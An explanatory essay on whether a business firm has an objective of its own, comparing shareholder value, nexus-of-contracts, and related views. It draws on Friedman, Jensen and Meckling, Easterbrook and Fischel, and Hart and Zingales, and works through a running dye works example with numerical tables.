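# Whether a business firm has an objective of its own

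## What it would mean for a firm to have an objective

A firm is an organization that produces goods or services for sale, whatever its legal form. A family bakery is a firm, and so is Walmart, which has 2.1 million employees. People commonly say that a firm wants to cut its costs or hopes to enter a new market, as though it had aims. Economists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether this way of talking describes anything real, and about what the people who run a firm ought to pursue on its behalf.

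### The parts of a company

Suppose four friends set up a works that dyes cloth for clothing makers. They register it as a corporation, or company, which is a firm that the law treats as a person. This means the dye works itself, not the friends, owns the vats, holds the lease and can sue customers who don't pay. The friends divide the ownership into 100 shares, keep some and sell the rest to people who have never seen the building. Each share gives its owner a right to one-hundredth of the profit and a vote in electing the board of directors, the small group that decides long-term strategy. The board hires a manager to run the works from day to day.

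In one year the works dyes 100 bolts of cloth, charges $10 a bolt and takes in $1,000. It spends $500 on wages, dyes and fuel, and another $350 on rent, loan interest and property tax. The landlord and the bank collect the same amounts in good years and bad. The shareholders get whatever remains, which is $150 this year and may be nothing next year. Economists call them residual claimants because they receive what is left after the company has paid everyone with a fixed contractual claim. *Other people's money*, a section of CORE Econ's introductory textbook, points out that when employees do their jobs well and revenue rises, the owners gain but the employees do not, unless they get a bonus or a promotion.

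The company's market value is what all its shares would sell for. If a share sells for $15, the dye works has a market value of $1,500. Buyers consider future profits as well as this year's, so market value and this year's profit can move in opposite directions. A manager who puts off repairing the vats adds to this year's profit, but buyers who hear of it will pay less for the shares.

The manager is paid a salary and owns little or none of the company. If he hires an incompetent friend, the shareholders bear the cost, whereas a sole owner who did the same would bear it herself. The board can dismiss him, and the shareholders can replace the board, but in a company with thousands of shareholders, each has reason to leave the monitoring to others.

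CORE Econ's *The structure of the firm* observes that an order in a market is a request the seller may refuse, whereas an order in a firm is a command. A manager can tell the firm's dyers to come in at eight, but can only try to persuade a clothing maker to buy. This chain of command, running from board to manager to worker, is a large part of why a firm looks like a single actor with a purpose, even though the people within it have different purposes and deal with one another.

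### What an objective function is

An objective function is a rule that ranks every outcome open to a decision-maker, so that the decision-maker can pick the best one. Having an objective in this sense requires both a consistent ranking and an entity that the ranking belongs to.

Consistency fails if the ranking runs in a circle. A manager who prefers red dye to blue, blue to green and green to red has no best choice, because she prefers another colour to whichever one she picks. A ranking can also have gaps. Suppose the board tells her to make both profit and employment as large as possible. If one plan yields $150 and eight jobs and another yields $100 and ten jobs, she cannot rank them from that instruction. Jensen (2001) argues on this ground in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that purposeful behaviour requires a single-valued objective,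 because nobody can maximize in more than one dimension at once.

That seems right, but a rule can take in several concerns and still be an objective function, provided somebody has fixed the weights. If the board counts each job as worth $30, the plans score 390 and 400, and the manager should choose the one with more jobs. If it counts each job as worth $20, they score 310 and 300, and she should choose the more profitable one. Jensen proposes market value as the objective, and he needs a further argument to justify that choice.

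"Profit" is also less definite than it sounds. In *Theories of the Firm*, the economist Fritz Machlup (1967) listed quantities that a profit-seeking firm might maximize, including the earnings of its existing equipment, the rate of return to its shareholders and the present value of all its future profits (their worth today, discounted for the wait). The best plan can depend on which of these the firm maximizes. In *A Theory of Competitive Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, Grossman and Hart (1979) argued that when people cannot trade claims on every future date and contingency, no single index combines profits across those dates and contingencies, so "maximize profit" has no clear meaning.

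The other requirement, that the ranking belong to something, is easier to overlook. One could rank the possible futures of the dye works by how much river water each uses. That ranking would be complete and consistent, but it would be nobody's objective, because nobody uses it to make decisions. For the dye works to have an objective of its own, the works itself must be able to make decisions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* criticizes an argument based on this requirement. According to that argument, if a firm is nothing more than contracts among people, there is nothing for its objective function to belong to.

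Behaviour can also fit a ranking even when nothing has that ranking. A physicist can describe water running downhill as seeking the lowest point, but no one concludes that the water wants to get there. A firm might likewise behave as if it maximized profit without having profit as its objective.

### Four questions

People who argue about a firm's objective can be asking what, if anything, the firm's behaviour in fact maximizes, whether the firm itself wants anything, what its managers ought to pursue, or what the law requires of them. Writers often slide from one of these questions to another, though they call for different kinds of evidence.

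Only observation can establish what firms' behaviour maximizes, and observers have long disagreed. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The Theory of the Firm* describes one tradition, running from Thorstein Veblen to J. K. Galbraith, in which firms are run for purposes other than profit, and another, associated with Herbert Simon, in which firms "satisfice", or settle for a good enough result. The claim that a firm maximizes something has content only if one specifies beforehand what it maximizes, because almost any conduct maximizes some list of goals if the list is long enough and the weights can be chosen freely. Machlup imagined a full list of a manager's satisfactions, including his chauffeur, his theatre tickets and the size of his staff, and thought it hopeless to derive definite predictions from it.

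Even if a hundred dye works do behave like profit maximizers, it does not follow that any of them wants profit. Each owner may just follow habits learned from a parent, and competition may have closed every works whose habits cost too much. CORE Econ gives this selection by competition as one reason for modelling firms as profit maximizers, and the reason holds whatever the surviving owners had in mind.

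A firm's legal duties and its actual behaviour can also differ. Sole owners have no obligation to maximize profit, though most will usually try to. In CORE Econ's example, a restaurant owner may serve the dishes she likes and employ her friends as waiters, at her own expense.

Michael Jensen's early work answers three of the questions. In the early 1970s he and William Meckling set out to restate in economists' terms Milton Friedman's view that executives are agents who serve the shareholders. According to Gindis's *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling’s Definition*, they agreed with Friedman on this but came to think that profit maximization did not describe what happened in firms. Their *Theory of the Firm* (1976) then called the firm a legal fiction and rejected talk of its objective function as "seriously misleading". Jensen thus held that managers should serve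 shareholders, that firms do not in fact maximize profit, and that a firm has no objective of its own. These views are consistent because the first is about what managers should do, which implies nothing about whether the firm itself has an objective.

What the law requires of a firm's managers is a separate question from what they should do. Martin Shkreli, as chief executive of the drug company Turing, raised the price of Daraprim fifty-fold and, according to a news article, cited a Delaware law that he said obliged him to maximize his shareholders' financial return. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, think he had the law wrong. In their view, he could have kept the price down by pointing to the harm to Turing's reputation, without fear of a shareholder suit. Even if he had the law right, one could still ask whether he should have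 raised the price and whether Delaware should have such a law. Hart and Zingales also separate the legal question from the question of what managers should do, and mostly pursue the latter.

### The firm as a black box

Economics students usually first learn a model in which the firm chooses the amounts of inputs and output that maximize profit. The model includes no board, no manager and no conflict within the firm. Jensen and Meckling called this firm a "black box" and complained that no theory explained how people with conflicting aims inside it come to maximize its profit.

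The box works as follows. Let *p* be the price of a bolt of dyed cloth, *q* the number of bolts and *C(q)* the cost of dyeing them. Profit is

*pq − C(q)*.

Profit rises as long as the next bolt brings in more than it costs, so the firm expands until the marginal cost, the cost of one more bolt, equals the price. Suppose the marginal cost at the dye works is *q*/10 dollars, where *q* is the number of bolts dyed, so the tenth bolt adds about $1 to costs and the hundredth about $10. At a price of $10, the works dyes 100 bolts. If the government then taxes each bolt at $1 and the price stays at $10, the condition becomes 10 = *q*/10 + 1, and output falls to 90 bolts.

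Critics objected that no real manager does such sums, and that many managers care about other things. Machlup answered them in his 1966 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1967, by asking what the theory is for. Economists might want to know what cotton textiles will cost, what a particular corporation will charge for them, how a rise in wages will affect textile prices generally, or how that corporation will respond to the rise. He thought ordinary price theory could properly answer only the question of how wages affect textile prices generally. It offers at best a guess about the single corporation's response, and that guess may prove wrong. The theory's firm is "only a theoretical link, a mental construct" by which the economist gets from the change in wages to the change in prices.

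Machlup compared this to a simple model of a cautious driver, which predicts that cars in general will slow down in fog but not that any given driver will. It would be odd to reject the model after interviewing one driver who did not slow down. He called it a "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" to mistake the imaginary firm for an organization such as General Motors. He also listed ten contexts in which people use different concepts of the firm. To accountants it is a collection of assets and liabilities, to lawyers it is a person with property and obligations, and in competitive price theory it is a puppet that can never have a will of its own.

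This is a good defence of the model, but it requires giving up any claim about real firms' aims. If the profit-maximizing firm is only a theoretical device, the model's success in predicting prices is not evidence that companies want profit, still less that managers should seek it.

The defence also has a limited range. Machlup thought the puppet served well under strong competition for two reasons. With very many firms, it is enough that some of them react as the theory supposes. Competition also keeps profits so low that a firm earning less than the maximum is in effect making a loss. Neither reason applies to a monopoly or to an industry of a few large firms. There, he said, the theory needs real firms, because explaining the price means explaining what particular organizations decided. He granted that "very many" firms face no vigorous competition, and that their managers have room to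 spend on staff, comforts or causes they consider worthy. The dispute over what managers should pursue matters most for these firms, since a firm under heavy competitive pressure has little room to pursue anything but profit. In his 1991 Nobel lecture, Ronald Coase, who pioneered the economic study of why firms exist, said that economists still treated the firm as a black box. He thought this extraordinary, because most resources in a modern economy are used inside firms, under administrative direction.

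### A choice between two processes

Suppose now that the manager of the dye works can choose between two lawful processes. The dirty one earns $150 but fouls the river and does $60 of damage to people downstream. The clean one costs more to run, earns $100 and does no damage. The figures come from Hart and Zingales, who measure the damage in money and assume that none of it falls on the shareholders.

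| Process | Profit | Damage to outsiders | Profit minus damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty | $150 | $60 | $90 |
| Clean | $100 | $0 | $100 |

Suppose there is no interest and the company produces once, pays out its profit and closes. Its shares are then together worth its profit, so its market value is $150 if it uses the dirty process and $100 if it doesn't. The dirty process makes the shareholders $50 richer and the people downstream $60 poorer, a net loss of $10.

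The dirty process ranks first by market value, but the clean one ranks first by profit minus damage. Both rankings are consistent, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one, and the law permits either choice. Shareholders may not want the process that maximizes the market value of their shares, since one who weighted the damage at more than five-sixths of its money value would vote for the clean process.

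Five positions are relevant to such a choice. Two are about whether the firm wants anything and three are about what managers should pursue, so a person can hold more than one.

- **Shareholder value:** managers should maximize the company's market value within the law.
- **Nexus of contracts:** the firm is the common point of many contracts among individuals and has no objective of its own.
- **Group agency:** a firm can form judgments and aims through its own procedures and act on them, which makes it an agent in its own right.
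- **Stakeholder theory:** managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including workers, customers, suppliers, creditors and neighbours as well as shareholders.
- **Shareholder welfare:** managers should pursue everything the shareholders care about, including their ethical and social concerns as well as their money.

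## The view that managers should maximize market value

People who hold the shareholder value view usually defend it by arguing about what a manager owes to the people he works for and how serving them affects everyone else, rather than by claiming that the firm itself wants to be valuable.

### Friedman's argument

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, was answering businessmen who said that companies had a "social conscience" and ought to provide jobs, end discrimination and avoid pollution. He replied that only people can have responsibilities, and that in a corporation the people in question are mostly its executives. His argument about them runs as follows:

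1. An executive is an employee of the people who own the business.
2. He should therefore run the business as those owners desire.
3. The owners generally desire to make as much money as possible while keeping to the law and to ethical custom.
4. So he should generally make as much money as possible within those limits.

The first two premises don't mention money. Friedman allowed that people might set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and said its manager should then aim to provide those services. Rock (2023), in *Easterbrook and Fischel on Corporate Purpose*, gives the commercial example of Vanguard, which is owned by the investors in its funds and hardly needs to maximize its own profit to serve them. So the objective in Friedman's argument belongs to the owners. If the four friends had founded the dye works to keep an old craft alive, his premises would imply that the manager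 should pursue that aim.

The first premise is legally imprecise, since the manager's employer is the company, but Friedman could say instead that shareholders elect the board that hires the manager. The third premise, which matters more, is a generalization about what people want, and Friedman offers no evidence for it. Most people who buy shares surely want a return, but it doesn't follow that they want the largest possible return regardless of the harm to other people. Hart and Zingales agree with Friedman that managers should serve shareholders, but disagree with him about the third premise.

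Friedman also argued that an executive who pursues social ends is in effect levying a tax. Suppose the manager spends $20 on a waste-water filter that the law doesn't require and that doesn't benefit the company. The shareholders receive $130 instead of $150. If he had raised the price of cloth to cover the cost, he would have spent the customers' money, and if he had cut wages, he would have spent the workers' money. Any of these people could have spent $20 of their own on cleaning the river if they had wished. Instead, the manager decided to take their money and how to use it. In a democracy, both decisions belong to government, under the control of voters, legislatures and courts. Shareholders choose the manager because he is supposed to serve them. Once he acts as a civil servant, Friedman said, that justification disappears, and the public should select him through a political process.

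Friedman added that executives would probably be bad at pursuing social goals. A manager who holds down his price to fight inflation may only leave his customers with more to spend elsewhere, or cause a shortage of his own product, and his training doesn't equip him to predict which. Friedman argued that people who considered social problems too urgent to wait for politics had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way without one. He did not object to a sole owner giving up profit for a cause, because she is spending her own money.

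The tax argument also depends on the third premise, which makes it weaker than it looks. Friedman says that an executive stops acting as the owners' agent only if he spends the money differently from how they would have spent it. If the holders of 80 of the 100 shares want the filter, a manager who buys it is doing what they want, and at most he is taxing the holders of the other 20. Friedman recognized this case, and complained that activists at General Motors were trying to make other shareholders pay for causes they had not chosen. But when shareholders disagree, a manager who refuses the filter also overrides some of them, and the comparison with taxation doesn't settle whom he should override.

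### The last claim on the company's income

Workers and lenders also contribute to the dye works, but Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two legal scholars who applied economics to company law, argued in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991) that the manager should serve the shareholders. Shareholders are the residual claimants, which means that the gains and losses from unusually good or bad performance fall on them. Easterbrook and Fischel concluded that shareholders therefore have the right incentives to make the decisions that contracts leave open. *The Win-Win That Wasn't* (Kovvali and Strine, 2023) quotes the main passage of this argument in order to criticize it.

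Suppose a new boiler would save the dye works $40 of fuel a year. If the boiler costs $30 a year, the shareholders gain $10, and if it costs $50, they lose $10. Their gain or loss equals the change in the total, because everyone else receives what they received before. The bank would be a worse judge of the boiler because it collects the same interest whether or not the works saves fuel. It has little reason to approve the purchase and, if there is any risk, some reason to block it. Workers might favour a plan that raised their wages by $20 but cost the company $50.

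The same reasoning can support giving only shareholders the right to vote. *The Argument from the Residual*, a chapter in a book on corporate voting, critically examines this version. The argument supports shareholder-only voting better than it supports market value as a goal, because a shareholder may be the best judge of boilers and still prefer to give up some profit for a cleaner river.

Easterbrook and Fischel argued that maximizing profits for shareholders "assists the other 'constituencies' automatically". They pointed out that a successful firm provides jobs for workers and goods for consumers. They also argued that even a firm that closes a plant in one town to open one elsewhere must benefit the new town more than it harms the old one, or the move would not be profitable. Kovvali and Strine (the latter a former chief justice of Delaware) answer that the firm may profit simply because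 it can pay the new workers less. They add that if the same conduct benefited everyone, it would not matter which group managers served.

This criticism concerns the boiler example's assumption that the other claims stay fixed whatever the manager does. Contracts can't ensure this, because nobody can foresee every event or prove every promise in court. Economists call such contracts incomplete. Suppose a manager tells a dyer, without putting it in writing, that her pay will rise by $30 after she spends a year learning to work vats that no other firm uses. At the end of the year he leaves her pay unchanged, and she can't use her skill anywhere else. The shareholders are $30 richer, but the total is no larger. It may soon be smaller, because the next dyer will have seen what happened and won't bother to learn. According to research that Hart and Zingales describe, managers may have to depart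 from maximizing short-run profit or value to encourage such investments.

A defender of shareholder value can argue that a far-sighted manager would keep his word to workers, because a reputation for cheating them lowers future profits and hence the share price. This is often true, but it is least likely to hold when the company is about to close or change hands, or when cheated workers have no way to warn future ones.

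The argument also fails when a company is close to insolvency. Suppose the works has $100 in cash, must pay the bank $100 in a year, and can put the cash into one of two plans. The safe plan returns $110 for certain. The risky plan returns $180 or nothing, with equal probability. If the works can't repay the bank, the shareholders don't have to make up the difference.

| Plan | Average return | Bank's average share | Shareholders' average share |
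|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $110 | $100 | $10 |
| Risky | $90 | $50 | $40 |

The risky plan is worse on average by $20, but it makes the shares worth more because the shareholders take the gains and the bank takes most of the loss. A manager who maximizes the market value of the shares will therefore choose the risky plan. The bank can protect itself by charging more interest or by forbidding certain plans in the loan agreement, but only against risks it foresees. The residual-claimant argument is therefore sound for a solvent company whose contracts cover most of the ways its managers could harm others, and weaker for a company that is closer to insolvency or whose contracts cover less.

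How far actual companies have moved is disputed. Kovvali and Strine cite an estimate by Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson that economic growth explained all of the rise in the value of American shares from 1952 to 1988, but only 25 percent of the rise from 1989 to 2017. The estimate attributes 44 percent of the later rise to a shift of rewards to shareholders, mainly from labour, and the rest to lower interest rates and a lower price of risk. So shareholders can gain a great deal without matching economic growth. The estimate doesn't establish that managers caused the shift by aiming at market value. Anna Stansbury and Larry Summers, whom Kovvali and Strine also cite, attribute labour's losses to a general decline in workers' power. They list pressure from shareholders as only one of the causes, alongside weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage and outsourcing.

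### Why owners with different tastes might agree

Even a manager who serves only the shareholders faces a problem, because shareholders want money at different times. One may be saving for old age, while another has rent to pay this week. The American economist Irving Fisher gave the classic treatment of this problem in *The Theory of Interest* (1930). He showed that the manager can ignore these differences if shareholders can borrow and lend freely. Economists call this the separation theorem because it separates what a company should invest in from when its owners want to spend.

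Suppose a company can buy a machine for $100 that will bring in $121 in a year and then wear out, and that anyone can borrow or lend at 10 percent. The $121 is worth $110 today, because $110 lent today grows to $121 in a year. Buying the machine therefore adds $10 to the company's market value. Suppose also that two people each own half the company and would each have to put in $50.

The patient owner wants to spend next year. If she lent out her $50, she would have $55 by then, but her half of the machine's return is $60.50. The machine leaves her $5.50 better off next year, which is worth $5 today.

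The impatient owner, who wants to spend now, is also $5 better off today, even though the machine ties up $50 of his money for a year. He can borrow $55 today against the $60.50 he will receive next year, put $50 of the loan into the machine, and spend the other $5. Next year, his half of the return pays off the loan exactly.

They would also agree to reject a machine that returned $108, because it would be worth only about $98 today. The patient owner might be glad to turn $100 into $108 if she had no better use for the money, but she could get $110 by lending it.

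The general argument is short. Let *W* be an owner's wealth in today's money, including the value of her shares, and let *r* be the interest rate. She can choose any spending now, *c*₀, and any spending next year, *c*₁, that satisfy

*c*₀ + *c*₁/(1 + *r*) = *W*.

The company's decision affects her only through *W*. With a larger *W* she can afford everything she could before and more, so she prefers it whatever her tastes are. The manager doesn't have to find out those tastes or weigh one owner's against another's. He needs to know only the interest rate and what each project will cost and return.

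Friedman's article has nothing like this. He said that owners generally want money, but owners who want only money could still quarrel about whether they want it now or later, and the separation theorem explains why they need not. It holds only under demanding conditions:

- Owners can borrow and lend at the same rate. If the impatient owner had to pay 25 percent, his $60.50 would raise only $48.40 today, less than the $50 he must put in, and he would oppose the machine.
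- Where the future is uncertain, people can trade claims on every future date and contingency, so that each has a price. Economists then say that markets are complete.
- The company is too small to affect any price. Hart and Zingales mention the General Motors shareholder who also buys cars, and who may want the company to charge less than the most profitable price.
- Owners agree about what each project will return.
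- Owners care about the company only for the money it brings them, and not about how it makes that money.

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, showed that even when markets are incomplete, shareholders will want their firm to maximize the net market value of its shares if each firm is negligible relative to the whole economy. This result is more useful for small firms than for a company that dominates its industry. Zierhut and Hara (2025) add that managers may be unable to calculate profit when markets are incomplete. Profit from an investment is the market value of future output minus the cost of present inputs, and the future output may have no market price.

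No real economy meets all these conditions. When one fails, the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect shareholders to agree, though this doesn't by itself show that another goal would suit them better.

### Judging managers by one measure

Another argument for market value is that shareholders need some way to tell whether the manager is doing his job. This would apply even if they disagreed about many things. Friedman granted that a manager's performance is hard to judge but thought that if managers worked for the owners' return, "at least the criterion of performance is straightforward". According to Kovvali and Strine, Easterbrook and Fischel argued that any other goal would let managers evade accountability.

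Suppose the manager of the dye works buys dyes from his brother for $30 more than another supplier would charge. If his job is to maximize market value, the extra $30 is plainly a loss, and he has to explain it. If his job is also to support local suppliers, he can say he was doing that, and the board will find it hard to prove him wrong. He may be sincere, since people easily come to believe that what suits them serves a good cause. Hart and Zingales want managers to weigh ethical concerns, but they call it legitimate to worry that such concerns could cover self-interest.

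Another advantage of share prices is that investors set them, not the manager. When investors trade, they risk their own money on their opinion of his work, and they have no reason to flatter him. A low share price can also lead to his removal. Friedman expected that if a manager's social spending lowered profits and the share price, either the present shareholders or new ones who took over the company would dismiss him.

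One objection is that share prices can be wrong. If a manager puts off repairing the firm's vats and investors don't find out, the share price rises with this year's profit. A manager whose pay depends on the share price has a reason to hide the delay. Kovvali and Strine think financial markets have serious blind spots about the future effects of what companies do. Many people trace the shareholder value movement to a speech Jack Welch gave in 1981 as head of General Electric, but in 2009 even he said that shareholder value was "a result, not a strategy" and that managers should not make the share price their overarching goal.

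Defenders of the view can reply that the manager should aim to maximize what the shares would be worth to buyers who knew as much as he does. They can read this aim into the passage that Rock quotes, where Easterbrook and Fischel speak of a promise to maximize the firm's long-run profits, "which in turn maximizes the value of their stock". On this reading, a manager who leaves the vats to rot has failed, whatever the current share price.

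I think the reply states the goal successfully, but it gives up part of the accountability argument, because nobody can look up what well-informed buyers would pay. A manager whose share price has halved can say that the market doesn't understand his plans, and the board may be unable to tell for a few years whether he is right. Still, the board will eventually see whether the profits arrive, which is a firmer check than anyone has on a manager who says he has been good for the town.

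### What the view implies for the two processes

Both processes are lawful, but the dirty one gives the dye works a market value of $150 and the clean one $100, so on the shareholder value view the manager should choose the dirty one. Friedman's exception for ethical custom probably doesn't change this, because his examples of what executives should not do include spending more to reduce pollution than the law or the company's interest requires. But if fouling the river drove away customers worth more than $50 in profit, the clean process would be more valuable, and Friedman would call choosing it ordinary self-interest.

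Easterbrook and Fischel thought of market value as a default term, which holds unless a company's founders choose another. If the four friends had announced from the start that the works would always use the clean process, buyers would have paid $1 for each of the 100 shares instead of $1.50, and nobody could have complained. Easterbrook and Fischel objected to changes that shareholders had no reason to expect. If a manager switched to the clean process after people had paid $1.50 a share, they would lose 50 cents on each one.

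None of this helps the people downstream, who lose $60 and were never party to any bargain. Friedman described the ideal market as one in which all cooperation is voluntary and everyone who takes part benefits, but the people downstream are not taking part. He considered protecting them a job for government. Easterbrook and Fischel saw a choice between changing the prices a firm faces and changing the firm so that it is less apt to maximize wealth, and they preferred to change the prices. If the government charges the works $60 for the damage, the dirty process earns only $90, and a manager who cares only about market value will choose the clean one. Any charge above $50 has the same effect. The manager doesn't have to measure the harm or care about it, and the same charge is effective for every dye works along the river.

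This division of labour is attractive where governments do their part. But the charge would reduce the company's profit from $150 to $100, so a manager who maximizes market value has reason to spend up to $50 to prevent it. Friedman's "rules of the game" exclude deception and fraud, but he doesn't say that they exclude lobbying. Kovvali and Strine argue that American companies have used their political power to weaken the outside protections that Easterbrook and Fischel relied on. If they are right, the case for the dirty process can't assume that government will deal with the river, because the manager's instructions give him a reason to prevent that.

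## The view that a firm is a web of contracts and has no objective

Jensen and Meckling agreed with Friedman that managers should serve shareholders, but their *Theory of the Firm* denies that the firm has an objective. Later writers often treated these two claims as parts of one theory, although neither implies the other.

### The argument of 1976

Jensen and Meckling begin with the contracts that a firm has with its workers, suppliers, customers and creditors, and they call contractual relations "the essence of the firm". Their argument against asking for its objective is short:

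1. Most organizations are legal fictions that serve as a nexus, or common point, for contracts among individuals.
2. Those individuals have objectives, which conflict.
3. The "behaviour" of the firm is the outcome of a process that brings their objectives into equilibrium, a settled state that none of them can improve on by acting alone. In this respect it resembles the behaviour of a market.
4. A firm is therefore not an individual, and it is "seriously misleading" to ask what its objective function should be or whether it has a social responsibility.

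When a bad harvest raises the price of wheat, the new price results from dealings between farmers and bakers, who want various things. No one thinks the wheat market itself wanted a higher price. On this view, the dye works has no objective of its own either. The dyers want higher wages, the bank wants its interest, the customers want cheap cloth and the manager wants a quiet life. Their bargains produce the 100 bolts a year. Jensen and Meckling add that it makes "little or no sense" to separate what is inside the firm from what is outside it, since a dyer and a customer are both just parties to contracts.

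Jensen and Meckling define a legal fiction as "the artificial construct under the law which allows certain organizations to be treated as ...". This differs from the everyday meaning of "fiction", because an artificial construct under the law can exist, as a national border does. So the definition doesn't show that there is no firm, or that the firm has no objective. To show that the firm has no objective, they need the premise that only individual human beings can have objectives, which they assume rather than defend. Jensen later said something similar in an interview that Gindis quotes, "firms don't act, only individuals act".

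The premise applies to more than firms, because Jensen and Meckling's list of legal fictions includes universities, hospitals, cities and the federal government. Anyone who accepts their argument about the dye works must also hold that a city has no objective when its council votes to build a bridge. Some people will accept that, but philosophers who believe in group agents reject the premise.

### What a part-owner's comforts cost

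If a firm's behaviour results from a bargain, economists can ask what terms the bargain will have. Jensen and Meckling concentrate on one part of it, the relationship between a principal and an agent. The principal engages the agent to act for her and lets him make some of the decisions. When both look after their own interests, the agent won't always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and what the principal still loses when the agent doesn't act in her interest (the residual loss).

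Their main example is an owner-manager who sells part of her company. Suppose a woman owns and runs a dye works that would be worth $1,500 if she spent none of its money on her own comfort. She values the first $100 of comforts, such as a handsome office, at $150, and the next four hundreds at $110, $80, $60 and $40. As sole owner she pays the full $100 each time, so she stops after spending $200, which leaves the works worth $1,300.

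Now she sells half the shares. Each $100 of comforts costs her only $50, because the new shareholders bear the rest, so she raises her spending on them to $400. The works is now worth $1,100. Buyers who foresee this will pay $550 for their half, not $650. She then has $1,100, counting the half she keeps, so she bears the entire $200 fall in value. The extra comforts are worth $140 to her, which leaves her $60 worse off.

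She would do better to let an accountant limit her spending on comforts. If he can hold her to $200 for a fee of $20, she ends up with $1,280. It doesn't matter who hires him. If the buyers do, they pay less for the shares, and if she does, she pays the fee from the company's money and her half is worth less.

| Arrangement | Spent on comforts | Her wealth | Worth of comforts to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
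| Sole owner | $200 | $1,300 | $260 | $1,560 |
| Sells half, no accountant | $400 | $1,100 | $400 | $1,500 |
| Sells half, with accountant | $200 | $1,280 | $260 | $1,540 |

In Jensen and Meckling's example, a manager who keeps 95 percent of the shares spends the firm's money on comforts until another dollar of them is worth only 95 cents to her. They thought this spending was probably not the most important source of conflict. A manager with a small stake may also stop looking for profitable new ventures because they are too much trouble.

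### Why a firm can be efficient without maximizing value

Even as sole owner, the woman doesn't maximize the market value of the works. She could raise it to $1,500 by working in a bare office, but she prefers $1,300 and her comforts. This isn't wasteful, because she values the comforts at more than they cost.

She had a reason to sell half the shares, though the sale looks more wasteful because she must then either overspend or pay an accountant. Suppose the cash lets her open a second works that leaves her $100 richer. With the accountant in place, her total is $1,640, up from $1,560, and the buyers have paid a fair price. The first works is worth $20 less than before, but no available arrangement would make either her or the buyers better off without harming the other. She could in principle sell half and keep her old habits with nobody watching, but buyers have no free way to make sure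 that she does. Jensen and Meckling argue that calling such costs inefficient is like calling the world inefficient because iron ore is scarce.

This is a good answer to anyone who measures companies against an ideal in which agents obey at no cost, but it is weaker against someone who proposes a workable reform. In a footnote, Jensen and Meckling concede that a feasible arrangement with net benefits would show the corporation to be inefficient, but they say supporters of that arrangement would have to explain why it hadn't already replaced the corporation. That reply relies heavily on good arrangements spreading. The argument also requires buyers to foresee the owner's conduct correctly on average. Buyers who paid $650 for half the works, expecting her to keep her old habits, would lose $100.

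Efficiency among the people who have contracts with a firm is not the same as efficiency for everyone, since it excludes outsiders such as the people downstream.

On this account, competition doesn't remove agency costs. If every dye works has a manager with expensive tastes, none of them loses customers to a thriftier rival. Monopoly doesn't increase agency costs either, because a monopoly's owners gain as much as any other owners from each dollar they stop a manager from wasting. This contradicts Machlup, who thought that managers had more room to indulge themselves where competition was weak. Bratton (1989) points out in *The "Nexus of Contracts" Corporation* that contractual theorists disagree about this. Harold Demsetz, an economist who shared the contractual approach, argued that no firm burdened with agency costs could survive strong competition, so managers' comforts will last only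 where they lower the cost of production. The idea of a web of contracts therefore doesn't settle how close firms come to maximum value.

### Whether a firm behaves like a market

In a company, a few people often decide on behalf of the rest. Suppose the seven directors of the dye works vote four to three for the dirty process. The manager gives the order, the dyers carry it out, and the three directors who lost the vote must accept the result. A market has no such step, and nobody sets the price of wheat for the whole market.

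Armen Alchian and Demsetz had tried in 1972 to explain such authority away. In a passage Bratton quotes, they said that a firm has "no power of fiat, no authority, no disciplinary action" beyond what exists in ordinary market contracting. They saw management as continuous renegotiation. On their account, a manager who tells a dyer to start on the red cloth is making an offer, which the dyer can refuse by leaving, just as a customer can refuse a price by shopping elsewhere.

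An employee can leave, but while she stays, her manager doesn't have to bargain with her over each task, because she agreed at the start to follow a range of orders that neither of them could list in advance. The economist Oliver Williamson built his theory on such agreements, in which people accept a "governance structure" to fill the gaps in incomplete contracts. He also thought of the firm as made of contracts, but Bratton notes that he and his followers recognized it as a single maximizing unit. A web of contracts can include an agreement to be governed, so the claim that a firm is made of contracts doesn't by itself show that it has no objective.

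Jensen and Meckling could still reply that each director votes for her own reasons. One wants profit, and another owes a favour to the supplier of the dirty dyes. The vote adds up their wishes, and the majority's choice in March may be inconsistent with its choice in June. This reply is partly persuasive, because an objective function requires a consistent ranking of outcomes, which a decision procedure doesn't guarantee. The market analogy describes company decisions poorly, but that doesn't show that a company has an objective. Whether it has one depends on whether a board's procedures can produce aims that stay consistent over time.

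### Whether a fiction can sign a lease

In Jensen and Meckling's definition, a firm's contracts are "among individuals", but soon afterwards they describe the contracts as between "the legal fiction (the firm)" and workers, investors, suppliers and consumers.

The second description fits the law better. Suppose the landlord of the dye works signed a lease with the company ten years ago. Since then every share has changed hands and the manager has retired, but the landlord still has the same tenant and the same lease. If the lease were a contract with the original shareholders and manager, somebody would have had to renegotiate it whenever one of them left.

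Gindis (2013), in *The Nexus Paradox*, objects that only legal persons can own property and make enforceable contracts, so the nexus at the centre of a firm's contracts must be a legal person with rights and duties of its own. Yet economists who explain firms by contracts usually leave out legal personality, and Jensen and Meckling mention it mainly to warn against it. Bengt Holmström, a leading theorist of contracts, said that any theory of the firm must explain why people make economic contracts with firms rather than with the firms' employees or owners, but he had no well-developed explanation. Gindis and Hodgson, in *The Legal Nature of the Firm*, argue that the prevailing contractual theories still lack one.

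Jensen and Meckling were wary of legal personality because they thought it encouraged people to credit firms with human qualities. In later work they wrote that a firm can no more be responsible than a lump of coal can. Gindis replies in *Legal Personhood and the Firm* that "person" has a narrower meaning in law. The word, which comes from the Latin for an actor's mask, refers to whoever or whatever can hold rights and duties. Early Roman law treated a slave as a thing, although he was a human being with a mind. Legal personhood is therefore distinct from having a mind, and a firm can be a legal person without having a mind.

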